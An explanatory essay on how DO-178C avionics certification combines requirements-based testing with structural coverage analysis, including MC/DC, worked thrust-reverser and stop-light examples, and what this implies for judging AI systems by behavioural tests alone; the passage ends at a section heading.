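# Why Avionics Certification Pairs Requirements-Based Testing with Structural Coverage, and What That Implies for Testing AI from Outside

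## How airliner software is approved, and the claim about testing AI

Aviation authorities use the guidance document DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, to approve the software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it on 13 December 2011. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, published the same text in January 2012 as ED-12C. The guidance covers software ranging from programs that move an airliner's control surfaces to programs that slightly reduce the crew's workload.

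A developer who follows DO-178C writes requirements, designs and codes the program, checks each step, and keeps records that the authority can inspect. Passed tests are only part of the evidence. The stated aim is software that does its job with "a level of confidence in safety" high enough to meet the airworthiness rules. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) of NASA's Langley Research Center reconstructed DO-178C's mostly unstated argument for why meeting its objectives should justify that confidence. They found no stated reason for many of the objectives.

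### Four editions, and what the law requires

RTCA published the original DO-178 in 1982 and a first revision in 1985. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in December 1992 after about three years of work. The joint American and European committee behind DO-178C first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. As Holloway and Graydon recount, its terms of reference required it to keep the new version compatible with DO-178B unless that would serve current practice badly. So the committee updated the old text and put most of its new material into separate documents on software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal (mathematical) methods. Explanations that engineers wrote for DO-178B therefore remain useful, and some are still among the best.

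No law requires a manufacturer to use DO-178C. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists as active, recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means, "but not the only means", of showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is not a regulation, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects, which includes satisfying every objective for the software in question.

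The European Union's regulator, EASA, takes the same position. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant propose an alternative, provided that it meets the relevant requirements, ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and receives the agency's approval for the particular product. Both regulators also let a company keep its established DO-178B processes for new projects if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or a higher one. A company that does this may not claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

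Applicants also have some freedom within the document. It contains objectives (for example, that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent), activities for achieving them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been met. Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may substitute other activities if the authority agrees, so they treat the objectives as the substance and the activities as suggestions.

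### From a failure in the air to a letter

The number of objectives a program must meet depends on how much harm it could do. In the aircraft's safety assessment, which is separate from DO-178C, analysts list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, consider what would happen if each one stopped or worked incorrectly, and sort the results by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five severity categories, each corresponding to a software level, also called a design assurance level (DAL).

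| Software level | Worst failure | Meaning of the category | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
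| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight rise in workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | 0 | 0 |

"Checked independently" means that the person who verifies an item is not the person who wrote it.

Software that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces belongs at Level A if it could drive the nose hard down near the ground with nothing able to override it, because the aircraft would be lost. A flight-planning aid might at worst drop out and leave the crew to make a routine change of flight plan themselves. The FAA gives routine flight plan changes as an example of a slight increase in workload, which makes the failure minor and the software Level D. A program's level does not depend on its length or difficulty. The same code might be good enough for one installation but not for another, and the FAA requires applicants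 who reuse old software to check that it is good enough for the new installation.

Software gets a letter, rather than the failure rate engineers give other parts of an aircraft, because its mistakes don't arise from wear or chance. For equipment in general, the FAA ties severity to probability. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. An engineer can estimate how often a pump seizes, but a mistake in a program has been there since somebody typed it. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) notes that software failures recur consistently under the same inputs or conditions, and has analysts assess the worst credible failure instead of a probability.

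The FAA distinguishes an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, from a failure, in which a component no longer works as intended. Errors can cause failures. The remedy for errors is what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that people have found and corrected the mistakes. A software level determines how much of that work a program needs, and is not a measured probability that the program will fail.

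### Requirements, code and verification

An imagined altitude warning illustrates the vocabulary. The aircraft's designers set a system requirement that the crew must hear a warning when the aircraft sinks below a selected height, and they assign the job to software. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do as a whole. One might be that the warning must sound within one second of the aircraft passing the selected height.

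Low-level requirements are detailed enough that a programmer can write the software directly from them, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. For the altitude warning, a low-level requirement might be to compare each new height reading with the stored limit and set the alarm after three consecutive readings below it. One high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and the developer must document how the two sets relate.

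A derived requirement is one that arises from a design choice and does not trace directly to any higher requirement. For example, if the team holds incoming readings in a queue of fixed length, somebody must decide what the program does when the queue is full, although no document about the aircraft mentions a queue. The resulting requirement can matter a good deal for safety (a program that discards the newest reading will warn late), and the people who assessed the aircraft's hazards could not have foreseen it. Developers must therefore send derived requirements back to the safety assessors, at Level D and every level above it. Holloway and Graydon count this reliance on a separate safety process among the foundations of the approach. They observe that if the high-level requirements misrepresent the system requirements, a program can satisfy every one of them perfectly and still fail to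 do its job.

Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C or Ada. A compiler then translates it into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Both steps can have more than one correct result. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a low-level requirement that x should be twice y. One programmer may write 2 times y, another y plus y, and a third y divided by 0.5. Compilers also vary, and two versions of the same compiler may produce slightly different object code from identical source code.

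Verification is the work of finding the errors that people introduced at each of these stages. It includes reviews and analyses of requirements, design and code, as well as tests of the finished program. It runs alongside development because, according to Hayhurst and colleagues, a group of four from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, nobody can practically test quality in at the end. They write that verification under DO-178B should ensure that the software carries out its intended function completely and correctly, and that it avoids unintended function, meaning behaviour that no requirement calls for. Testers can check intended function by going through the list of requirements, but they have no such list for unintended function.

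The levels differ in how far their objectives reach into the program. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument at Level D has two steps: the high-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft needs, and the executable object code satisfies those requirements. Nobody has to test low-level requirements at this level, and both regulators leave the design description and source code out of the data that define the certified design, though they can ask to see any of the developer's records. Low-level requirements and source code enter the argument at Level C, which accounts for much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62. Level B adds more independent checking and a few more objectives. On the same reading, Level A adds nothing to the main argument about the product, and everything new there serves to justify more confidence in that argument.

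### Black boxes and white boxes

Software engineers commonly sort tests by what the tester can see. A black-box tester chooses inputs, runs the program and compares the outputs with the expected ones, without looking at the code. To test the altitude warning this way, the tester would simulate a descent and check that the alarm sounds. A white-box tester reads the code and chooses inputs that make the program take particular branches. In the altitude warning, this tester would notice the branch that handles a full queue and choose inputs that fill the queue.

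DO-178B used neither term. Hayhurst and colleagues also avoid both because they can mislead. They particularly object to "white-box testing" because it tends to hide the necessary connection to requirements. Someone who derives a test from the code can easily end up confirming only that the code behaves as written. Under DO-178B and DO-178C, the developer uses requirements-based testing, taking both the inputs and the expected results from written requirements.

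The usual two terms also conflate where a test comes from with what someone observes while it runs. An engineer can write a test entirely from a requirement and then record which lines of code it executed. The test is the same, but the engineer learns something about the program that its outputs alone would not have shown. Aviation practice combines the two in this way, so neither term fits it. Tests of low-level requirements are hard to classify for another reason. Their writers know a lot about the design, because those requirements describe it, but, as Hayhurst and colleagues note, they need not know the source code.

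### The claim about AI

Testers often judge an AI system from outside, by giving it a chosen set of inputs and scoring its outputs. This is called behavioural evaluation. It is convenient because the same test can be used on two systems that have nothing in common inside, or on one whose maker keeps the internals secret. This convenience can lead to a stronger thesis, that such testing gives assurance that does not depend on how the system works. That thesis contains two claims.

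(a) People can write and run behavioural tests without knowing the system's architecture.

(b) Passing those tests justifies the same confidence in the system whatever its architecture.

Claim (a) is about how tests are made, and Hayhurst and colleagues argue for it well in the case of ordinary software. They favor testing from requirements because it "is done from the perspective of the user", and because engineers can prepare the test plans and cases while they are still developing the requirements, when there may be no code to look at.

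Claim (b) concerns how much confidence passing a test justifies. Its most famous defender is Alan Turing, although he was writing in 1950 about thought, not safety. He proposed judging a machine by whether its typed answers could pass for a person's. He answered the objection that the machine might be doing something very different from what a person does by saying that this need not trouble us if it played the game well enough. Applied to safety, the argument would be that a system that behaves well under test deserves trust, whatever its mechanism. Implementation-independent assurance is confidence of this kind, which would hold equally whatever produced the behaviour.

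A small example from Hayhurst and colleagues shows the difference between the claims. A program must report when a stop light is red. One programmer writes code that reports red when the red lamp is lit, and another writes code that reports red when the green and yellow lamps are both unlit. In line with (a), someone who has seen neither program's code can write a test for each colour, and both programs will pass all three. But if every lamp were dark, only the second program would report red. According to (b), the three passes justify equal confidence in both programs.

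The avionics precedent bears mainly on (b). Certification practice already accepts something close to (a), since its tests come from requirements and the people who write them need not see the code. But at Levels A, B and C, a developer whose program passes every one of those tests must still carry out structural coverage analysis, which means measuring which parts of the code the tests exercised and accounting for any they missed. DO-178B includes this step on the view that tests against requirements cannot, by themselves, show the absence of unintended functions.

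## Why the standard asks for more than tests against requirements

The committees that wrote DO-178B and DO-178C left most of their reasons out of the documents. Much of the reasoning they did record is in DO-248, a companion volume of questions and answers that clarifies the guidance without adding to it. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduced two answers from an early edition, DO-248A. FAQ 43 explains the purpose of structural coverage analysis, and FAQ 44 explains why a developer may not write tests from the code instead. Both questions are still in DO-248C, the edition that accompanies DO-178C.

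### The order of the work

Engineers start by writing test cases for the high-level and low-level requirements. They run these tests on small parts of the program, on parts working together, and on the software running on its hardware. Normal cases use the kind of input expected in operation, and robustness cases use abnormal input, such as an altitude reading far below sea level.

The next step is requirements coverage analysis, in which an analyst checks that every requirement has test cases and that those cases meet the criteria for normal and robustness testing. This applies to high-level requirements at Levels A to D and to low-level requirements at Levels A to C. The analyst does not need to read the code.

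Structural coverage analysis starts only after the team has finished and reviewed that comparison. The engineers then find out which parts of the code the tests ran, typically by running the same tests again with a tool that records what was executed. The software level determines how finely they examine the code. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the committee reworded the guidance to make clear that engineers must also analyse how well the tests exercised the connections between components.

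Finally, the developer must account for every part of the code that the tests missed. Doing this last makes the results easier to interpret, because every listed requirement already has tests. If some code still has not run, the reason can't be that the testers forgot a listed requirement.

### What a full set of tests can miss

Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons why a set of tests that covers every requirement may still not test the software thoroughly.

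The requirements may be incomplete. Almost any sizable program acquires structure that nobody could have predicted from its top-level specification, and the committee introduced derived requirements to deal with this. But a derived requirement helps only if somebody writes it down. Suppose the team building the altitude warning decides what happens when its queue of readings is full, but forgets to document the decision. Nobody then writes a test for a full queue, and the analyst who checks requirements coverage finds nothing wrong, because every listed requirement has a test.

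The requirements may also be too coarse. "The warning must sound within one second" could be exactly what the aircraft needs, but the programmer might meet it by smoothing the readings one way over land and another over water. A test that simulates a descent over land exercises the requirement but never runs the code for water.

Lastly, the program may do something that no requirement calls for. For example, a programmer may have left in a laboratory routine that silences the alarm whenever a particular maintenance signal arrives. No test sends that signal, so the program passes every test, and more diligent testing against the requirements would not reveal the routine.

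In all three cases the alarm sounds when it should, so an observer who sees only the outputs would miss the lines of code that never ran. An engineer could find them from a record of which code ran.

Hayhurst and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that nobody had defined objective test measures of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. They think that drawing conclusions about a program's quality without testing every possible input "is fraught with danger". They name this lack of better measures as one cause of the reliance on structural coverage.

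### What the committee claimed for coverage

The committee gives three purposes for structural coverage analysis in its answer to FAQ 43. The analysis provides evidence that the developer verified the code structure to the degree the software level requires, helps demonstrate that the code has no unintended functions, and establishes how thorough the requirements-based testing was.

The standard asks for more than requirements-based tests because software can contain unintended functions. The committee was satisfied that these tests, together with requirements coverage analysis, give enough evidence about intended function. While drafting DO-178B, however, its members realised that the tests could not fully provide such evidence about unintended function, since code with no link to a requirement might never run during testing and could still affect safety. They therefore turned to structural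 coverage analysis, which they called "a technically feasible solution".

The committee claimed "a greater level of confidence", not proof, that a program has no unintended functions when tests show that it implements every intended function properly and coverage analysis shows that all its code is reachable and adequately tested.

It was right not to, because coverage analysis can miss unintended function in code that the tests ran, if the function appears only under some other combination of inputs. The analysis can expose unintended function in code that the tests never ran. The two stop-light programs, for example, disagree when every lamp is dark. Three tests, one for each colour, run all the code in both programs. They even satisfy the strictest measure, the one for Level A, under which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Yet neither the test results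 nor the coverage figures reveal the disagreement.

Summaries of the rule therefore need careful reading. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* gives a provisional list of the claims that the guidance and its supporting documents make about coverage. One is that structural coverage analysis identifies the unintended functions in the software. The stop light is a counterexample to that wording, but not to the more careful wording of FAQ 43.

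Under a note to FAQ 43, code counts as exercised only if somebody also compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. George Romanski, who runs the verification company Verocel and sat on the DO-178C committee, told Electronic Design about companies that measure coverage with tests of high-level requirements. He said their sales pitch is that if measurement is on during startup, half the code may be covered before any real test begins. Romanski thinks auditors should reject this. His firm counts only tests of low-level requirements, because those describe what each piece of code is supposed to do.

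### Four passed tests and a wrong program

Hayhurst and colleagues also show how coverage analysis can expose an ordinary coding error. In their example, the requirement is that the output be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B where A belongs. The team has already accepted four test cases as adequate.

| Test | A | B | C | Output required | Output of the faulty code |
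|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | true | false | false |

The program passes all four tests. If the code were correct, these tests would also meet the Level A coverage requirement, but they don't meet it for the faulty code. The faulty program returns false whenever B is false, so the tests cannot show that the "exactly one of B and C" part works in that case.

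An engineer who sees the shortfall has to create the missing test, and for that must go back to the requirement. One obvious candidate is A true, B false and C true. The requirement calls for true and the program answers false. The coverage figure did not identify the mistake. It told the engineer that these tests did not suit this code, and the comparison with the requirement did the rest. (How often this happens on real programs is a matter for experiment, and one constructed example cannot settle it.)

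### Why tests written from the code do not count

Structural testing, in which developers read the code and write tests to execute it, is the obvious remedy for unexecuted code. The 1985 edition, DO-178A, required it without defining which kind or how much each software level needed. DO-178B dropped the requirement, and in FAQ 44 the committee explained why developers may not use structural testing to fill gaps in coverage.

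A tester who works from the code cannot discover that it omits a requirement. If the programmer forgot the altitude warning, there is no warning code to prompt a test. The tester also tends to assume that what the code does is correct. Given the faulty line above, they would write down true as the expected result when B is true and C is false, whether or not A is true, and record a pass.

For these reasons, Hayhurst and colleagues see little value in structural testing. They write that at best it confirms that the object code and the processor implement the source code properly. It does not even show that the code has no unintended functions, because a test written from the code of an unwanted routine will pass as long as the routine works.

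Pothon notes that the committee added a paragraph to DO-178C to make explicit that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. Romanski complained to Electronic Design about vendors of "magic" tools that analyse a program and generate tests from its structure. He said that using the tools this way violates DO-178C, and that the engineers who check compliance should reject the practice.

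All of this follows from treating coverage as a measurement of the tests. Hayhurst and colleagues call it "a measure, not a method or a test", and they dislike the common phrase "MC/DC testing" (MC/DC is the Level A measure) because it suggests that MC/DC is a kind of testing. Holloway writes that anyone who says Level A software needs MC/DC testing is either using the language very loosely or does not know what they are talking about. If the requirements-based tests cover the code well enough, the developer writes no more tests.

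Measuring coverage also gives testers a stopping point. Romanski points out that testing could go on indefinitely without an agreed limit, and that the industry settled on one based on coverage. The limit is therefore partly a convention, and a program that reaches it may still contain errors its developers haven't found.

### What to do with code that no test reached

When the analysis turns up unexecuted code, the developer has to find out why it did not run. DO-178B lists four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

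If the requirement exists but its tests are inadequate, the engineers add or correct test cases. For the land-and-water example, they would simulate a descent over water.

If the requirements are inadequate, the developer corrects them first and then writes tests from the corrected version. If the missing item is a derived requirement, as with the undocumented rule for a full queue, it also goes to the safety assessors, so investigating an unexecuted branch can uncover a safety issue nobody had considered. But a team in a hurry could write a "requirement" that merely describes the code it found, and the tests would then have the bias that FAQ 44 warns about. The coverage figures would look the same either way, so reviewers have to judge whether the new requirement makes sense.

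The code may be there by mistake. DO-178B used the term "dead code" for code that cannot run. DO-178C added the wider term "extraneous code" for any code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. The laboratory routine in the altitude warning would be an example. As Pothon explains, the developer should remove extraneous code. It may stay in the source only if it is not in the executable program, and the developer must show that it is absent and have procedures to keep it out of future releases.

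The code may also be deactivated, meaning the developer included it on purpose but does not intend it to run in this installation. An example is an option for a different aircraft model. The developer can keep deactivated code but must justify its presence.

Sometimes the unexecuted code comes from the compiler, which may insert instructions, for instance to make a program faster. Romanski says his company's tool flags any such instructions that the tests do not cover. At Level A, the developer must verify any inserted code that does not trace directly to the source. Pothon reports that DO-178C made this verification a separate objective and extended it beyond compilers to the other tools that help produce the executable program.

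### The argument behind the rule

An assurance case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The assurance case behind DO-178C is unstated, and Holloway began reconstructing it by looking for the assumptions it would rest on.

The most important of these concerns the relation between correctness and safety. DO-178C is about showing that software meets its requirements, so critics often remark that it is not a safety standard, and Holloway agrees that this is strictly true. But the guidance assumes that the requirements the safety assessors hand over include everything necessary for an adequate level of safety. Under that assumption, software that meets its requirements is also safe enough, though Holloway points out that correctness does not imply safety in general.

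This short form of the argument leaves out a premise. For correctness to imply safety, the software must do what the requirements say and also do nothing else that could cause harm. The altitude warning could meet every requirement on a perfect list and still silence itself when the maintenance signal arrives. No finite set of ordinary tests can establish that the software does nothing else harmful, so the committee uses structural coverage analysis to try to provide some evidence of it.

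The documents make a reasonable case for measuring coverage at all, but a much weaker one for the amount required at each level. Holloway found that the rationale section of DO-248C says only that the measure for Level C was deemed satisfactory, and that a stricter measure was considered sufficient for the greater hazard at Level B. It says more about Level A, describing a compromise between exploring all of a program's logic and what was practical, based on experience from three aircraft programmes. In the full reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon likewise observe that the "warrants", the explanations of why the evidence supports a conclusion, are hard to discern.

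### Where evidence from outside is enough

At Level D, the simplest case, developers don't have to measure structural coverage or submit source code. Pothon explains that the main benefit of not asking for the code is that it makes it easier to use commercial products whose vendors won't supply it. But the developer must still be able to regenerate the software later, which Pothon says seems difficult without the source code.

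For more critical software, section 12.3 of DO-178C covers alternative methods, including exhaustive input testing. If a component is simple and isolated enough for engineers to list all its possible inputs, they may be able to test every one in place of other verification. The stop-light program qualifies because its three lamps can be on or off in only eight combinations. A tester who tries all eight will include the one with every lamp off and see the two programs disagree. If a program gives the right answer in all eight cases, it doesn't matter how the programmer wrote it.

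This works only if the component has no memory. Suppose a program counts its readings and behaves differently after the thousandth. Eight correct answers would be little evidence that it always works. Somebody has to look at the design, or isolate the component very well, to rule out such behavior. Memory also greatly increases the number of cases. The altitude warning responds to three consecutive readings. If each is a 16-bit number, there are about 280 trillion possible sequences, and a machine running a million tests a second would need almost nine years to try them all.

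The second alternative is product service history, which uses a long record of flying without trouble as evidence about the software. The FAA describes it as an acceptable way to satisfy one or more objectives if it gives an equivalent level of confidence. Pothon lists what the applicant has to discuss. The history must be relevant, which means a known configuration, an account of any changes to the software, and a similar use and environment. The applicant must count flight hours for software that runs continuously, but the number of demands for software that runs only when called on, such as landing-gear software. Problem records must be good enough to analyse. The committee set no minimum length, but an applicant who wants the history to replace more of the other evidence needs a longer history.

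Deactivated code is also on that list. If part of the program was switched off while the software was in service, the service history provides no evidence about that part. So an applicant who relies on service history must still know something about which code was running.

The committee gives no guidance in DO-178C on software reliability models because "currently available methods do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It acknowledges that people have published many methods for predicting reliability from development metrics, such as the software's structure or the rate at which testers detect defects. Holloway (2015) quoted the passage for readers without access to DO-178C in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a system safety mailing list.

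This passage concerns only predictions from development metrics, though people sometimes cite it as a rejection of statistical evidence in general. An engineer can learn the structure of the software, one of the passage's two examples, only by looking inside it, so the committee distrusted these predictions even when their data came from inside the software. Estimating a failure rate directly from tests is difficult for a separate reason, because the rates for catastrophic failures would demand an enormous number of tests. The committee was writing about the methods available at the time, so the passage also leaves room for better ones.

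DO-333 is the supplement to DO-178C that covers formal proof. According to Pothon, each supplement adds, changes or deletes objectives of DO-178C for a particular technique, and developers who use that technique should use the supplement. In a formal proof, an engineer shows mathematically that a program, or a precise model of it, has some property for every input the proof covers. DO-333 allows such analysis to replace structural coverage under certain conditions. This is reasonable because coverage checks whether a sample of inputs was good enough, and a proof about all inputs does not rely on a sample.

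Even if a developer proves that the altitude warning sounds on every dangerous descent, the program could still do something else that is unwanted. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing beyond them. The proof also requires an exact description of the program, which is more than an engineer needs to record which lines ran.

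## How structural coverage is measured

The simplest way to measure coverage is to record which lines of a program ran. That leaves a lot out, because one line can contain a choice that depends on several conditions, and a single test can run the line without trying most of them. Stricter measures record what happened inside each choice.

An imagined thrust reverser makes it possible to compare these measures. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and one that opens in flight can be catastrophic. The requirement is to deploy the reverser when the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground. The code reads:

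`if lever and (on_ground or test_mode) then deploy;`

test_mode does not appear in any requirement. Perhaps a programmer added it so that mechanics could operate the reverser while the aircraft was on jacks, with no weight on its wheels, and forgot to remove it.

### Four tests that pass

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, quote the definitions in DO-178B's glossary. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no logical operators such as "and" or "or". A decision is an expression made of conditions and zero or more such operators. The reverser's line therefore contains one decision with three conditions. A comparison such as "altitude greater than 2500" counts as a single condition. Decisions also occur outside "if" statements, for example where a program stores the result of "A or B".

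A tester who works from the requirement knows about the lever and the ground and can try all four combinations. The tester leaves test mode off, since nothing in the requirement gives a reason to turn it on.

| Lever | On ground | Test mode | Required | What the code does | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | deploy | deploy | Test 1 |
| true | false | false | stay stowed | stay stowed | Test 2 |
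| false | true | false | stay stowed | stay stowed | Test 3 |
| false | false | false | stay stowed | stay stowed | Test 4 |
| true | true | true | deploy | deploy | No |
| true | false | true | stay stowed | **deploy** | No |
| false | true | true | stay stowed | stay stowed | No |
| false | false | true | stay stowed | stay stowed | No |

All four tests pass. The program is wrong in one row out of eight, and in that row the reverser opens in the air.

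### Six measures

Statement coverage means that every executable statement ran at least once. Test 1 alone achieves it, but would have given the same result if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Hayhurst and colleagues quote Glenford Myers, author of a classic book on software testing, as saying the measure is so weak that it is "generally considered useless".

Decision coverage requires that every decision come out both true and false, and that the tests use every entry and exit point in the program. Tests 1 and 2 are enough for the reverser's line, but they would also pass if the code ignored the lever and checked only on_ground.

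Condition coverage requires every condition to take both values, regardless of the decision's outcome. Two tests can achieve this without the reverser ever opening, one with only the lever condition true and the other with only the lever condition false. Condition/decision coverage combines this with decision coverage, so the reverser must open in at least one test. Two tests still suffice, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. A program that checked only one of the three conditions would pass both.

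Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires each condition to change the decision's outcome on its own. John Chilenski of Boeing and Steven Miller of Rockwell's Collins division developed it. Their 1994 journal article, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, published two years after DO-178B adopted MC/DC, defines it as requiring engineers to demonstrate each condition's effect by running the program.

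Multiple condition coverage means that the tests tried every combination of conditions, which for the reverser is all eight rows.

Table A-7 of DO-178B contains three of these measures.

| Measure | Software levels | Do the four reverser tests achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B and C | Yes |
| Decision coverage | A and B | Yes |
| Condition coverage | None | No, test_mode was never true |
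| Condition/decision coverage | None | No, for the same reason |
| MC/DC | A | No, test_mode never changed the outcome |
| Multiple condition coverage | None | No, they try four combinations of eight |

DO-178C also requires MC/DC at the highest level, as Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* notes.

*An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001), a report for the FAA, links each of the three required measures to something testers can overlook. If a statement never ran, they overlooked a function. If a decision came out only one way, they overlooked a special case. If a condition had no demonstrated effect, they overlooked a situation in which that condition alone should have determined the system's response.

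The same table has a fourth objective, for Levels A to C, which covers the connections between components. Data coupling is one component's dependence on data that another controls, as when the reverser code relies on another component to determine that the aircraft is on the ground. Control coupling is one component's influence over whether and when another runs, as when a scheduler calls the reverser routine. Tests could exercise every decision inside both components and never exercise the link between them. Other measures follow each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it, but DO-178B has no explicit objective for these.

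### The missing test

To show that a condition affects the outcome, an engineer looks for an independence pair: two tests with different outcomes where only that condition could have made the difference. Tests 1 and 3 form a pair for the lever, and Tests 1 and 2 form one for on_ground.

Test mode can affect the outcome only when the lever is true and on_ground is false. Its pair is therefore Test 2 and a test that nobody has run, with lever true, on_ground false and test_mode true. Chilenski analysed an expression of this form, "A and (B or C)", and also found a single pair for C. Every set of tests that achieves MC/DC for this code must include the one row where the program is wrong.

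Under the requirement, the reverser must stay stowed while the aircraft is off the ground, so the new test fails and exposes the fault.

Condition coverage would have revealed the gap in this example, because test_mode was never true in any test. But suppose the team had also run the last row of the truth table, with test mode on and everything else false. That test passes, and adding it gives the set condition/decision coverage. It doesn't detect the fault, because nothing inside the brackets can affect the result while the lever is false. Only MC/DC and multiple condition coverage would still reveal the gap.

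At Level B, decision coverage is enough, and the original four tests would have achieved it. Finding test_mode would then have depended on a reviewer reading the code.

If the programmer had written just "lever and on_ground", the same four tests would have achieved MC/DC, because MC/DC measures how well tests cover a particular program.

Chilenski makes the same point with a program that takes the lengths of three sides and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or no valid triangle. One programmer checks validity first and then works out the type, while another works out the type first and then has a separate validity check for each type. One invalid triangle is enough to make the first program's validity check fail, but the second program needs an invalid case of each type to make all its checks fail. Chilenski concludes that requirements-based tests good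 enough for one implementation may not be enough for another.

### The price of thoroughness

Multiple condition coverage requires testing every combination of inputs, so a decision with n inputs needs 2^n tests. MC/DC usually needs only about n+1, because the first condition requires a pair of tests and each further condition can often reuse an existing test and add only one.

Hayhurst and colleagues compare exhaustive testing with MC/DC for 36 inputs. Testing all of the roughly 68.7 billion combinations at 100 tests a second would take about 21.8 years. At the same rate, an MC/DC set of 37 tests would finish in under half a second.

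Decisions of that size are rare. Chilenski counted every logical expression in the software of five Level A units, from five systems on two airplane models.

| Conditions in the expression | Number of expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 |
| 2 | 2,262 |
| 3 | 685 |
| 4 or 5 | 522 |
| 6 to 76 | 296 |
| Total | 20,256 |

About 81 percent of the expressions have a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. About 96 percent have three conditions or fewer, so even exhaustive testing would need at most eight combinations for each. MC/DC eliminates the most test combinations in the few hundred long expressions, one of which has 76 conditions.

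Hayhurst and Veerhusen nonetheless cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75 percent of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74 percent said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive. The number of test runs is unlikely to account for all of the difficulty and cost. When a pair of tests is missing, an engineer has to go back to the requirements to find out why, which takes much longer than running a test.

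Chilenski also estimated what the extra tests buy. With N conditions there are 2^N combinations, and since each can come out true or false, there are 2^(2^N) possible logical functions. Each different test settles the outcome for one combination and so rules out half the remaining functions. After M tests, the chance of having detected a wrong function is

P = 1 − (2^(2^N − M) − 1) / 2^(2^N).

Three true-or-false conditions can define 256 different logical functions. One test, the minimum for statement coverage, has about a 50 percent chance of detecting that the code implements the wrong function. Two tests, the minimum for decision coverage, raise the chance to 75 percent, and the four tests needed for MC/DC raise it to 94 percent.

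These figures need caution because the formula accounts for how many tests are run but not which ones. The reverser's four original tests also score 94 percent, although they miss the fault that an MC/DC set would certainly expose. The formula also treats every wrong function as equally likely, but programmers make some mistakes far more often than others. Chilenski acknowledges that he does not know whether tests that satisfy MC/DC would find more real errors than the same number of random tests.

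### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

DO-178B's glossary defines MC/DC strictly. To demonstrate a condition's effect, the engineer changes that condition and holds every other one fixed, an approach called unique-cause MC/DC.

The strict definition cannot be met when a condition appears twice in a decision. Suppose the programmer had written the reverser's decision as "(lever and on_ground) or (lever and test_mode)". The logic is the same, but the glossary counts each appearance of lever as a separate condition, and no test can change one while holding the other fixed.

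This limitation is serious in theory but matters much less in practice. Chilenski calculates that 64,594 logical functions depend on all four of their conditions, and that programmers can write only 2,154 of them with each condition appearing once. But only 72 of the 20,256 expressions from real avionics contained conditions where changing one always changed another.

Masking MC/DC avoids the problem. An input masks another when it makes the other's value irrelevant. A false input to an "and" masks the other inputs, and so does a true input to an "or". Masking MC/DC allows several conditions to change between the two tests of a pair, as long as only one of them can affect the outcome.

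For the lever, unique-cause MC/DC allows three pairs in the original code and masking MC/DC allows nine. One of the additional pairs is Test 1 and the last row of the truth table. All three conditions change between them, but the expression in brackets stays true, so only the lever can have changed the outcome. Test mode still has only one pair, so masking MC/DC still requires the missing test.

Masking lowers the theoretical minimum number of tests for the expression with 76 conditions from 77 to 18. But when Chilenski applied both forms to real avionics expressions, he found little difference in their estimated ability to detect errors, and he recommended masking as the preferred form because more sets of tests satisfy it. In February 2001, the members present at a meeting of the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators' software specialists, agreed that masking should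 be acceptable. The paper behind that decision, which Hayhurst and colleagues reprint, warns against relying on comparisons of error detection because MC/DC exists to judge whether the requirements-based tests were adequate.

### Recording what ran

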